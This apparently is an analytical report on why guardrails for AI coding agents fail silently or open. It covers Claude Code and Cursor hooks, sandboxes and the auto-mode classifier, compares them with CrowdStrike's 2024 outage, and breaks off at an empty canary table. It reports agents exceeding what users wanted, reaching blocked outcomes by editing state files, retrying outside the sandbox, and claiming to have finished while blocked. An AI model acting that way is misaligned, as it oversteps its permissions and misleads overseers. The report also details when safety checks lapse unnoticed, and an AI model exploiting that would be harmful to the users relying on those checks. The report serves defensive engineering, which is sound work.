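On most days a guardrail has nothing to block, so a user whose guardrail works sees the same thing as a user whose guardrail never runs. If an agent tries something dangerous on one working day in 200, a working guardrail blocks nothing in about 90 percent of months. A broken one never blocks anything, so a month without a block is almost no evidence of whether the guardrail works.

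Gazzola and colleagues found that 53 percent of failures in ordinary programs were silent, even though users wanted the missing result. Users aren't waiting for a guardrail to intervene, so they are less likely to notice when it doesn't.

Claude Code gives users few clues that a hook has stopped working. According to Anthropic, a successful hook's output goes to a debug log and doesn't appear in the conversation. The `/hooks` command lists the hooks in the user's settings whether or not their scripts can start.

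Companies that collect usage data from Claude Code can see how many hooks ran and how many succeeded, but a guard that wrongly allows everything presumably counts as a success. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic added a record of each tool call that a rule, a hook or the sandbox had blocked or flagged. Administrators could have used this record to spot a guard that no longer blocked anything, but Claude Code stopped sending it six days later.

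### What Claude Code does when a hook fails

A hook that runs before a tool call can block it through its exit code. Claude Code reads 0 as success and 2 as a refusal. It treats any other code as a "non-blocking error", so it shows the user a short notice and lets the call continue.

Suppose the agent asks to edit `~/.ssh/config` and Dana's guard should stop it.

| What happens to the guard | Exit code | Claude Code's default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
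|---|---|---|---|
| It finds `.ssh` in the path and refuses | 2 | Blocks the edit and gives the model the reason | Blocks the edit |
| It crashes halfway through | Usually 1 | Lets the edit continue, with a notice | Blocks the edit |
| The shell can't find the script | 127 | Lets the edit continue, with a notice | Blocks the edit |
| It reaches its time limit, which is ten minutes unless Dana changes it | None | Lets the edit continue | Blocks the edit |
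| It catches its own error and finishes normally | 0 | Lets the edit continue, without a notice | Lets the edit continue |

Where the edit continues, it still has to pass the permission rules, so Dana's deny rule may yet catch it.

Unix programs conventionally use exit code 1 for failure, so a programmer may end a guard with `exit 1` to refuse an action. The guard won't block the action unless it also prints a valid refusal in JSON. The rules also vary by event. Code 2 can't undo a tool call that has already run, and when a hook handles the creation of a worktree, any code except 0 stops the worktree from being created.

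Some guards fail closed by luck. Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script, so a guard run with `python3 guard.py` blocks the call if someone deletes the file. Node, which runs JavaScript, exits with code 1 in the same situation, and the call goes ahead.

On Windows, an unrelated program can change what happens when a guard fails. If Claude Code can't find Git Bash, an ordinary hook that fails before a tool call can block the call by default. Once Omar installs Git for Windows, the same failure lets the call through. Anthropic advises setting `onFailure` explicitly, which gives the same result with or without Git Bash.

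Anthropic added that setting for command hooks and web-based hooks on 8 October 2026, and for hooks in agents built with its software kit on 3 November. On 14 October it also changed hooks that plugins run inside Claude Code itself. If such a hook can't receive a request or return its answer, Claude Code now blocks any action that the hook could have blocked.

Even with `onFailure: "block"`, a refusal in JSON is lost if the user's shell prints a greeting first, because the output is then treated as plain text, and plain text with exit code 0 counts as success. A guard that refuses with exit code 2 avoids this, because code 2 blocks the call whatever the script has printed.

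### Eleven hooks that couldn't start

In one Claude Code session, eleven hooks failed to start 6,865 times because the path of the project folder contained a space. These figures come second-hand from Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, which summarises issue 81458 in Claude Code's public tracker. Mercer is a pen name for the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells connections between agents and other services.

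Suppose Dana's project is in `/Users/dana/My Shop`, and her settings specify the hook as `$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks/guard.sh`, without quotation marks.

1. The shell replaces the variable with the project's path.
2. It splits the result at the space, because nothing marks the path as a single item.
3. It tries to run a program called `/Users/dana/My`, with the rest of the path as an argument.
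4. No such program exists, so it stops with exit code 127.
5. Claude Code records an error and lets the tool call continue.

The script worked, so a test by hand would have passed. Someone who tests a guard usually opens its folder and types `./guard.sh`, or lets the terminal complete the path and add the missing quotation marks or backslash. Neither method runs the faulty line in the settings. Even a developer who did run that line would see no problem if their folder names had no spaces.

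Putting quotation marks around the path fixes this, as does adding an `args` list, even an empty one, to the hook's entry. With `args`, Claude Code starts the program directly, so no shell can split the path.

The 6,865 missed runs average about 624 per hook. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each failure before a tool call should produce an error notice, so the user may have had thousands of chances to see the problem. Perhaps the user's version didn't show the notices. It's also quite possible that they scrolled past in a long session that nobody was reading closely.

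Mercer also mentions a Reddit report from the same week about a plugin that, by one person's estimate, lost roughly 45 percent of its activations to silent failures. The causes included a wrong list of folders to search for programs and a Windows placeholder that has an interpreter's name but doesn't run scripts. Because of such placeholders, a guard's installer should run the interpreter once rather than only check that a file with that name exists.

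### Refusals that got lost in Cursor

A hook can start, reach the right decision and still fail to block a command. In July 2026 a Linux user reported in *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* that Cursor sometimes ran a command after a hook had refused it. Cursor's log showed exit code 0 and an empty or incomplete reply from the hook.

Cursor receives a program's last output and the notice that it has ended separately, so it could act on the notice before reading all of the output. If the unread part contained the refusal, Cursor treated the hook as having succeeded without a refusal. The user's hooks were written in compiled languages such as Go and Rust and finished almost at once. The fault appeared when the agent made many shell calls at the same time. Rewriting a slow guard in a faster language could therefore have made it less reliable.

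Cursor's staff confirmed the defect. As a temporary workaround, they suggested having the hook wait about 50 milliseconds before exiting. They also advised users not to rely on a hook alone to block risky commands, and said Cursor's built-in controls on automatic commands would be more dependable until a fix arrived. Refusing a command through the hook's exit code would presumably have worked, since Cursor did receive the exit codes.

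A terminal keeps reading until a program's output ends, so the user would have seen the refusal every time they ran the hook by hand. A single test inside Cursor could easily have passed too.

The user found the fault in version 2.0.4 but not in 1.7.54, and the timestamps in those package names are from October 2025. If the user's finding is right, the defect was about nine months old. Cursor had confirmed a similar report in March 2026 and closed it, and both faults may have had the same cause.

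Another Cursor report, *beforeShellExecution hook*, describes a guard against `git push` that built its JSON reply by pasting in the text of the command. When the command contained characters that made the JSON invalid, such as quotation marks, Cursor ignored the reply and allowed the command. The guard's author could have tested it on a plain `git push`, seen it refuse, and reasonably concluded that it worked. The user fixed the problem by building the reply with `jq`, which handles such characters properly. Cursor's staff wrote in response that for security hooks "fail-open behavior is the wrong default".

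### Guards that hide their own errors

In an August 2026 report titled *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Windows user said that Cursor's command-line agent never ran their hooks. The hooks should have kept the agent out of Claude Code's settings folder, but it read files there.

The user had good reasons for this diagnosis. The script rejected the same request when they ran it by hand. They had also set `failClosed`, Cursor's counterpart to `onFailure: "block"`, so Cursor should have blocked the action if the hook failed to start. And there was no sign that a separate hook, meant to add a test phrase to the agent's context at the start of the session, had run.

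Cursor's staff replied that the hooks were running. On Windows, the agent began the JSON it sent with a byte-order mark, an invisible character that some software puts at the start of a text. The script's JSON reader rejected the text, and the script's error handler then returned "allow". Cursor received a normal reply from a hook that had apparently worked, so `failClosed` did not trigger.

The hand test passed because the user's sample request had no byte-order mark. Once the script removed the mark before reading the JSON, the guard blocked the agent. A handler that answered "deny" would have exposed the fault on the first day, because the hook would have blocked every action it covered.

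*When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) describes the same mistake in a script that Git runs before it saves a change. The script got its list of forbidden patterns from a Python program that needed the PyYAML add-on. Without PyYAML, the program produced no list, and the script exited with 0, as if nothing were forbidden.

The developer had three copies of Python on the machine, and the everyday one had PyYAML. The guard worked in ordinary sessions and in any casual test, but a session that searched for programs in a different order could pick a copy without PyYAML. The guard should have treated an empty pattern list as an error, since a guard with no patterns is useless.

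Logs don't necessarily help people notice such faults. In *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, a user checked Cursor's hook log and found that every hook had finished with exit code 0, so a search for errors would have found none. But the hooks had all returned nothing, because Cursor had sent a Unix-style path that didn't work on Windows.

### Sandboxes that never start

A user can turn on a sandbox that their computer can't run. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs Bubblewrap and `socat`, a small program that relays network traffic. Anthropic says that if either is missing, or if the platform isn't supported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. In May 2026 the documentation also mentioned a warning, but this only helps if someone is watching the screen, which is unlikely when an agent runs overnight.

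Users may notice indirectly that the sandbox has stopped working. In one of its modes, Claude Code skips permission prompts for commands that run inside the sandbox. A user who loses the sandbox should presumably start to see those prompts again, unless they have turned prompts off altogether.

The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting fixes this by making Claude Code exit at startup if it can't provide the sandbox. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.83* added the setting in March 2026. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so the setting keeps the agent from starting there, and Omar would have to work inside WSL2.

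Another setting, "strict sandbox mode", has a name that is easy to misread. It stops the model from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox, but it doesn't control what happens when the sandbox can't start. An administrator who wants both protections has to set both options.

Testing by hand is also misleading. Claude Code lets users run a shell command by typing it after an exclamation mark at the prompt, but these commands usually run outside the sandbox even when the sandbox works. To test the sandbox, the user has to ask the agent to run the command.

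If Codex can't find Bubblewrap on Linux, it shows a warning at startup and falls back on its own helper program, according to OpenAI. The helper needs a system feature that some Linux installations restrict, so OpenAI still recommends installing Bubblewrap. Bike4Mind's *Sandbox Troubleshooting*, which covers a less well-known agent, describes a default like Claude Code's, in which the agent shows a warning and then runs commands without a sandbox, even though the user has enabled sandboxing.

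### Should a broken guardrail block the action?

The argument for failing closed is that people soon fix a guard that blocks their work. Cursor's staff and *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* both favor failing closed for security checks, and Anthropic's October changes at least make it an option.

The case for failing open is that a guard that fails closed can cause a serious stoppage, often over a trivial fault. If a company's guard runs on a central server and its hooks fail closed, an outage of that server stops every developer's agent at once. A broken guard on shell commands may also block the commands the agent would use to repair it. A user with a deadline is then likely to delete the guard or turn off every hook, and may never restore them.

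There is some evidence that people loosen guardrails that get in the way of work. Hartherz, in *Claude Code Sandbox*, explains why a software team let sandboxed commands use every Unix socket on the machine. (Programs on the same computer use these sockets to exchange data, for example with a database.) The team judged the risk acceptable because otherwise the agent couldn't run its tests in the sandbox, and would either do its job badly or run outside the sandbox more often. This is only one team, and its sandbox worked, but people would presumably be less patient with a guardrail that blocked all work for no reason.

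Much of the dispute depends on how long a silent failure lasts and how many users remove a guard that blocks them, and nobody seems to have measured either. Suppose a guard breaks for 100 users on the first of 250 working days. If it fails open and each user notices after 100 days, they go a total of 10,000 days without protection. If it fails closed, users who repair it lose no days of protection, but each user who removes it is unprotected for all 250. Failing closed is worse only if more than 40 users remove the guard. If users notice a silent failure after ten days instead of 100, the threshold falls to four.

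This treats all unprotected days as equally bad, but a day without the guard that protects SSH keys is worse than a day without the one that checks code formatting. It therefore makes sense to split the policy by how much harm the action could do. Dana might split it as follows.

| Action | If the guard fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the project's tests | Continue, with a notice | The usual result of a mistake is lost time |
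| Editing a file that Git tracks | Continue, with a notice | Git can restore the last saved version |
| Deleting files, or editing anything in `.ssh` | Block | There may be no other copy |
| Finishing a task | Continue | A block sends the model back to work, and it can't repair a hook that won't run |

Claude Code enforces the last row itself by ignoring `onFailure` on hooks that run when the agent finishes. Mercer likewise warns against turning every hook failure into exit code 2, and recommends doing so only for hooks meant to prevent an action.

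The split has to be in the configuration, because a crashed script can't check how serious a request is. Dana can register the guard twice, with an `if` condition on each entry. The entry for deletions and key files would have `onFailure: "block"`, and the entry for everything else would let work continue if the guard fails. When Claude Code can't tell which commands a piece of shell text will run, it starts the hook regardless of the condition. Some unclear commands would therefore also trigger the strict entry, which is safer than skipping it.

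All deletions have to go in the strict group, including harmless ones, because a broken guard can't determine whether `rm -r ../cache/*` empties a cache in the project or a folder outside it. Dana's users would have to clear their caches by hand until the guard is fixed.

She should also keep the deny rule for the SSH keys, because Anthropic describes the `if` condition as best-effort and recommends permission rules for a firm allow or deny. A rule can miss a path, but it doesn't depend on a script or interpreter that might be missing.

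A block also needs a message that reaches a person. When Cursor blocked every edit because it had run imported hooks in the wrong shell, the agent still reported that it had finished. In an overnight session, a guard's failure can go unnoticed until morning even if it fails closed. A self-test at startup would report the fault while the user was still at the keyboard, whether the guard fails open or closed.

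## What did CrowdStrike's July 2024 failure reveal about testing security software?

A guard that fails open can stay broken for months before anyone notices. The defect behind CrowdStrike's outage had also been there for months without causing trouble before a faulty update brought down computers around the world within minutes. It was a mismatch between two components, much like a hook that reads a field the agent no longer sends. CrowdStrike later published a detailed account of how the defect got past each of its tests.

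CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that companies use to detect and block attacks through a sensor installed on each computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent new detection rules to its Windows sensors, and the computers began to crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than one percent of all Windows machines (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Many of them ran critical services, so airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled procedures and some emergency call centres stopped working. At a hearing that September, Congressman Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

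### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

Each template in the sensor has a field for each fact about an event that a detection rule can examine. CrowdStrike's engineers write a rule by putting a pattern in each field. The sensor's Content Interpreter then compares these patterns with what is happening on the computer.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), sensor version 7.11 introduced a template for named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers sometimes abuse. The template defined 21 fields, but the code that collected their values supplied only 20.

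The company released version 7.11 on 28 February, but the missing value made no difference until 19 July. Until then, every rule that used the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter didn't need to look at the value.

1. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two new rules for the template. One had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
2. Sensors that were online downloaded the file and loaded the rules.
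3. The next time Windows notified a sensor of named-pipe activity, the interpreter compared the event with the new rules.
4. It looked for the 21st value in a list of 20 and picked up whatever was in memory just past the end of the list.
5. It treated this as the address of a piece of text. The code did check that the address wasn't zero, but this one was a meaningless number, so it passed.
6. The address didn't lead to valid memory, and the attempt to read it failed. The sensor was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows couldn't just close the faulty program, and the whole computer crashed.

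According to CrowdStrike's full analysis, the rules in the July update matched the template's written definition, and the fault was in the sensor software that customers had been running since February. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) makes the rules sound malformed because it says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21.

In *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), Microsoft examined crash reports from customers' machines and independently confirmed that CrowdStrike's software had read past the end of its data. Microsoft didn't trace how the rules file led to that error and could not observe CrowdStrike's testing, so the explanation of why the tests passed depends on the company's own account. The Stack, a technology news site, reported complaints that CrowdStrike's analysis ignored the organisational causes. That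 criticism seems fair, since the analysis covers what each test missed but barely addresses why the company had settled for those tests.

### Why every check passed

CrowdStrike ran the template's 12 automated test cases on every version of Windows it supported. But somebody had chosen the data for the test rules by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time, so the tests exercised the same 20 values on each version.

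The stress test on 5 March used a rule that matched any value, to find out whether a large number of matches would overload the computer. This was a sensible way to test performance, but the interpreter presumably never had to read the 21st value, no matter how long the test ran or how many machines it used.

Sensor releases also go through a Microsoft certification programme, in which the sensor runs with the latest rules available at the time, so the tests for version 7.11 couldn't have included a rule that CrowdStrike wrote in July.

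The Content Validator, a program that checks new rules before release, compared the July rules with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields. A rule with a pattern in the 21st field was valid under that definition. CrowdStrike had not checked either the rules or the definition against the sensor.

Finally, CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of earlier rules among the company's reasons for releasing the July rules. CrowdStrike had released one rule for the template on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked as expected. Their success was good evidence about the fields they had used, but not about the 21st field.

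Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified at the hearing, said staff had followed the process and the rules had passed validation. He called the failure "a perfect storm", which suggests several unlikely things going wrong at once. If four independent checks each miss one defect in ten, together they miss only one in 10,000. But the 12 test cases, the stress test and the earlier releases all relied on the same wildcard, so for this defect they amounted to one check, and the validator was the only other one.

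### The slow route and the fast route

CrowdStrike had two ways of sending changes to customers. For new sensor software, it ran automated and manual tests, then released the software to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

New rules reached customers much faster. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates a day, and Meyers told the committee that each one went to all customers "in one session". He said the company had not treated the rules as code, because they were only configuration information. Cautious customers who stayed two versions behind on the sensor still received new rules when everyone else did. By the July failure, nearly five months after the release of version 7.11, many of these customers were probably running that version or a later one.

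The fast route existed because attackers change their methods quickly, and customers go without a new rule while it is being tested. It's less clear that this update was urgent. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), published the day after the crash, says the update was meant to target named pipes that attackers were already using. In the review published four days later, CrowdStrike described it as gathering data on "possible novel threat techniques", which sounds as if it could have waited.

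The slow release route failed as well as the fast one. Sensor 7.11 went through dogfooding and its staged February release without anyone noticing that it lacked a value, because no rule yet needed that value. The sensor's staged release could not have exposed the defect even if it had taken a month, but staging the July rules would have exposed it on the first few machines.

### The repairs, and which would have been enough

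The dates in the table come from CrowdStrike's analysis and summary, both published on 6 August 2024. The company later confirmed in written answers to the committee that it had added the run-time checks.

| Repair | Date | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of fields with the number of values when building the sensor | Written 19 July, in use 27 July | Yes, if CrowdStrike had done it in February |
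| Check at run time that a value exists before reading it | Added 25 July, general release due 9 August | It would have prevented the crash, but the new rule might not have worked |
| Supply the missing 21st value | General release due 9 August | Yes |
| Test each template with a specific pattern in every field | Done for existing templates by 6 August | Yes, because a test machine would have crashed |
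| Allow only wildcards in the 21st field of this template | Done by 6 August | Yes, but only for this defect |
| Make the validator use the number of values the sensor actually supplies | Due 19 August | Yes |
| Test every new rule before release, including in the interpreter | Done by 6 August | Yes, if the test included some named-pipe activity |
| Release rules in stages, starting with a small group | Done by 6 August | No, but far fewer machines would have crashed |
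| Let customers choose when to receive new rules | First controls available by 6 August | Only for customers who chose to wait |

It's more useful to compare the repairs by what other defects they would catch, because with hindsight it's easy to find a check that would have caught a known one. Counting the fields takes little effort and works on every template, but it would miss two fields in the wrong order because the total would still be right. A test with a specific pattern in every field could also catch the swapped fields, provided that it checked for the right alert. Running every new rule on a real sensor doesn't require anyone to guess what might be wrong, and it's probably the repair that CrowdStrike most obviously lacked. An observer quoted in The Stack mocked the company for not loading the file on an actual Windows machine.

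The run-time check needs more care, because it might have turned the crash into a silent failure. If the interpreter had detected that the 21st value was missing and continued without it, the computers would have kept running, but the new rule would presumably have matched nothing, and CrowdStrike's customers would have had no reason to complain. Dana's file-protection script also fails silently when `jq` passes it an empty string. A missing value has to produce both a safe result on the machine and an alert that reaches somebody.

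Staged release was the only fix on the list that would have limited the damage from a defect nobody had thought to test for. Limiting the damage matters more when an error is hard to undo. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet downloaded them. Machines that had already crashed couldn't simply download a correction. Somebody had to restart each one and delete the file by hand before CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

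### McAfee in 2010 and Microsoft Defender in 2023

Before CrowdStrike's failure, another security update had damaged the computers it was meant to protect. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook `svchost.exe`, an essential part of Windows, for a virus. Affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned that the error occurred on Windows XP with Service Pack 3, a widely used version of Windows at the time.

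According to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, McAfee's spokesperson said the update had passed the company's quality tests. A day after the release, a McAfee executive explained that a recent change to the company's test environment had let the faulty file through, in a statement AFP quoted in *McAfee* (2010).

404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010) gives more detail from a question session with a McAfee engineer. An experienced employee had altered the test environment to match one government customer's, and nobody had changed it back. The altered environment hid the fault on XP with Service Pack 3. This is one attendee's account of what the engineer said, though it fits the company's public statement. If it's accurate, McAfee had stopped testing a configuration it used to cover, and the people reading the test results didn't know.

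Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) notes that the fault also apparently affected only users who had turned on a type of scan that was off by default. McAfee first estimated that fewer than one in 200 of its customers had the problem. Among other remedies, it planned a laboratory where customers could submit a copy of their standard setup for McAfee to test updates on.

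Microsoft had a similar failure on 13 January 2023, when an update to its Defender security software deleted people's shortcuts to their programs. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, blames incorrect detection logic in an optional rule meant to restrict what Office macros can do. Only customers who had set that rule to block were at risk. Four builds of the update contained the fault, according to a Microsoft notice relayed by the reseller AppRiver (2023). Woodgate does not explain why testing missed it. The test machines may have had the rule turned off or set only to record what it found, in which case their shortcuts would have survived.

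| Failure | Machines at risk | What testing apparently lacked |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | Windows XP with Service Pack 3 and an optional scan turned on | An ordinary setup of that kind, after a change made for one customer |
| Defender, January 2023 | Windows machines with one optional rule set to block | Unknown, but possibly a machine with that setting |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Windows machines with sensor 7.11 or later that were online when the rules went out | A rule that used the 21st field; almost any Windows machine would have done |

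McAfee needed a particular kind of test machine to catch its fault, and Microsoft may have needed one too. CrowdStrike could have tested on a thousand customer setups and still missed its fault if the rules it tested all had a wildcard in the last field. A test plan therefore has to vary the data as well as the machines.

The remedy CrowdStrike adopted in 2024 was already well known. Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007, then began releasing updates gradually and moved code out of the kernel. He asked whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when designing its own process. Microsoft has since made such precautions part of its programme for security vendors. According to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, members now commit to testing how they would respond to an incident.

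### How far the comparison with agent guardrails goes

CrowdStrike's failure was highly visible, and the company withdrew the rules within 78 minutes. The Cursor defect that lost some hooks' refusals seems to have lasted about nine months. CrowdStrike's defect also hardly depended on the customer's setup, because any named-pipe activity could trigger it and Windows programs use named pipes all the time, so one test machine would have been enough to catch it. One machine isn't enough for Dana, whose guard may fail only for someone who uses WSL, has a space in a folder name or starts the agent in a subfolder.

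The difference in visibility comes partly from where the software runs. Microsoft notes that kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary program. A hook is an ordinary program, so when it crashes, the agent keeps running. This isolation keeps Dana's mistakes from crashing anyone's computer, but it also makes them easy to miss. Security companies that move code out of the kernel, as Symantec did, may face the same trade-off. Meyers agreed at the hearing that a crash outside the kernel is limited to one program. If that program was looking for attacks, the user's computer still works but has less protection.

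The 142 days before the crash are a closer parallel. During that time, a CrowdStrike component couldn't do what its definition specified, but every test and every customer's experience suggested that it was fine. A broken guardrail also seems fine until the agent tries something dangerous. If it fails open and allows the action, the fault may go unnoticed even then.

Some of CrowdStrike's repairs are hard to apply to agent guardrails. CrowdStrike could count the fields when it built the sensor because it wrote both the template and the code that filled it. Anthropic could do the same within its own harness. Dana doesn't build Claude Code, so she can't compare her script at build time with the requests it will receive, and can only check each request as it arrives.

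Treating configuration as code also makes sense for agent guardrails. If Dana tests every change to her script but edits the shared permission rules directly on everybody's machines, she has recreated CrowdStrike's two release routes, one for code and a less tested one for configuration. One mistyped deny rule can remove as much protection as a bug in the script. The same applies to agent developers who change a product through feature flags.

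Dana can also use the kind of test that would have found the missing value. Her script depends on the working directory only when a deletion uses a relative path, so a test that deletes `/Users/dana/old` passes whether or not the request includes a working directory, just as a wildcard matched whether or not the 21st value existed. She needs two short tests for each of the four fields the script relies on, eight in all. One should give a different result when the field changes, and the other should leave the field out and check that the script refuses.

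The validator's mistake is common among people who write hooks. If a hook and a sample request both come from the same documentation, they can match perfectly even when the documentation is wrong, as in the guide that gave the wrong field names for VS Code hooks. Dana should take her samples from the agent version her users run, and take them again after an update.

Staged release is the hardest of CrowdStrike's repairs to copy for agent guardrails. It works by stopping a rollout when the first group of machines shows signs of trouble, and a crashed computer is an obvious sign. If a new guardrail never starts on a tenth of those machines, they will run as smoothly as the rest, and the developer will see no reason to stop the rollout.

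## What do dogfooding and canary releases catch, and what do they miss?

A unit test tests a guard on inputs that its developer thought of. Dogfooding exposes the guard to whatever comes up in the developer's daily work, and a canary release adds machines the developer has never seen. Either can expose a defect that the tests missed, but only if it affects one of the machines involved and somebody notices it.

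### Six weeks with one developer's own guard

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* is a small but detailed record of dogfooding by one independent researcher, Hassan Hassanzadeh Aliabadi. Three AI agents worked daily in a collection of text files and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. A hook called `guard.py` checked each shell command for destructive operations. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all from the six weeks to 15 October 2026. Out-of-date documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, and only six were destructive or risky actions.

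Daily use showed that the guard blocked some harmless commands and missed some destructive ones. It searched the raw text of each command for forbidden patterns, so it blocked a documentation edit that only quoted a forbidden command. The same thing happened again weeks later. The guard's pattern for `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, matched only when `reset` came straight after `git`. It missed commands with an option between the two words, which is common when an agent specifies a folder. Splitting each command into its parts before checking it would help with both faults, because the guard could then skip options and recognise quoted text.

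Neither fault depended on the machine, and a unit test could have caught either one if somebody had thought of the input. Dogfooding is probably best at finding faults like these, because real work produces phrasings that nobody would have included in the test cases.

It can also expose side effects. To stop agents from editing outdated copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that fetched the latest versions in the background. The timer kept running during agent sessions and sometimes caused file conflicts partway through. A check that paused the timer during sessions fixed this.

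In the paper's 74 Claude Code sessions, the guard blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions (commands that delete a folder and everything in it) and all four attempts to overwrite shared Git history. The paper doesn't classify the other six deletions. They may have been routine clean-ups that the guard was right to allow, so 13 out of 19 isn't a success rate.

The counts give an idea of how often ordinary use tests a guard. Recursive deletions came up about once every four sessions, so there were regular chances to notice a broken deletion guard. A guard for SSH keys might go untested for months.

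Better models can reduce those chances further. An agent had once wiped uncommitted notes with a hard reset, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated the situation and ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, six times, three with the guard and three without. The model saved the changes first every time and never tried the reset, so the runs didn't test the guard.

All of this comes from one person, who designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and judged the results. Mistakes that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi corrected in conversation with the agent, without recording them, are missing from the 118. Someone who writes a guard also knows what it should block and is more likely than a customer to notice when it doesn't.

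### What Anthropic learned from its own staff

A company can dogfood on many more machines. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on its employees' sessions before offering it to customers. In this mode, a separate AI model, the classifier, does most of the approving that the user would otherwise do. It doesn't check read-only tools or edits inside the project. For most other actions, it first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

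Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the employee wanted. The classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6 percent, but it blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions, which would have made the mode tiresome to use.

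The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also drew those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the sample.

Results from other tests vary widely. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt, and auto mode reviewed the same commands. The testers refused 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), using tasks that deliberately left the target, scope or risk of an action unclear.

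| Test | Dangerous actions | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff sessions | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Anthropic's generated data leaks | 1,000 artificial cases | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's study with paid testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | Dangerous ones among 253 actions that changed something | 81% |

The rows are compatible, because the tasks differ and Anthropic strengthened the classifier during 2026. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17 and 81 percent to the difference in workload. But a low error rate on staff traffic doesn't carry over to every kind of work.

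Part of the 81 percent comes from actions the classifier never saw. More than a third of the actions in the test were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When agents didn't have the command-line tool they expected, they tended to get the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Anthropic's engineers presumably have their usual tools installed, so this may seldom happen in their sessions. Even among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

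A project's own files can also change what a command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, which normally removes temporary build files. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another. They tested auto mode on 102 tasks that hid a harmful step inside an ordinary-looking tool, and 62.7 percent ended in harm, compared with 14.8 percent on another set of 682 tasks. They used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so these figures don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. Still, any check that reads only the command can miss this kind of harm, and a company that dogfoods mostly on its own well-kept projects could easily overlook the problem.

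### When staff and customers use different builds

Dogfooding is weaker evidence if staff aren't running what customers run. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced part of this to a change on 26 March. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn too. The bug passed code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and dogfooding. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

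The agent kept working without its earlier reasoning, and nothing crashed. The bug escaped detection much as a silent guardrail defect would, although no guardrail failed. It also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which automated tests probably rarely include.

Two experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. InfoQ (2026) blames the failure to catch all three of that spring's problems partly on staff using different builds. That goes further than Anthropic's account, which implies using the public build wouldn't have been enough to expose this bug.

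Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. This is a sensible change because it takes little effort and removes one difference between staff and customers. But using that build won't give an engineer on a Mac any experience with PowerShell.

Another of the three problems was an instruction to the model to keep its answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, revealed a 3 percent drop in performance. Anthropic said it would add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues, for changes that might make the model less capable.

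### The arithmetic of a canary

Suppose a new version of Dana's guard fails on a share *p* of all machines, and she first gives it to *n* machines chosen at random. The guard has a 1 − *p* chance of working on each machine, so the chance that it works on all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the canary includes at least one machine where the guard fails is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If people notice only some of the failures, *p* has to be multiplied by the share they notice.

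| Machines that fail | Failures noticed | Machines in the canary | Chance of noticing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
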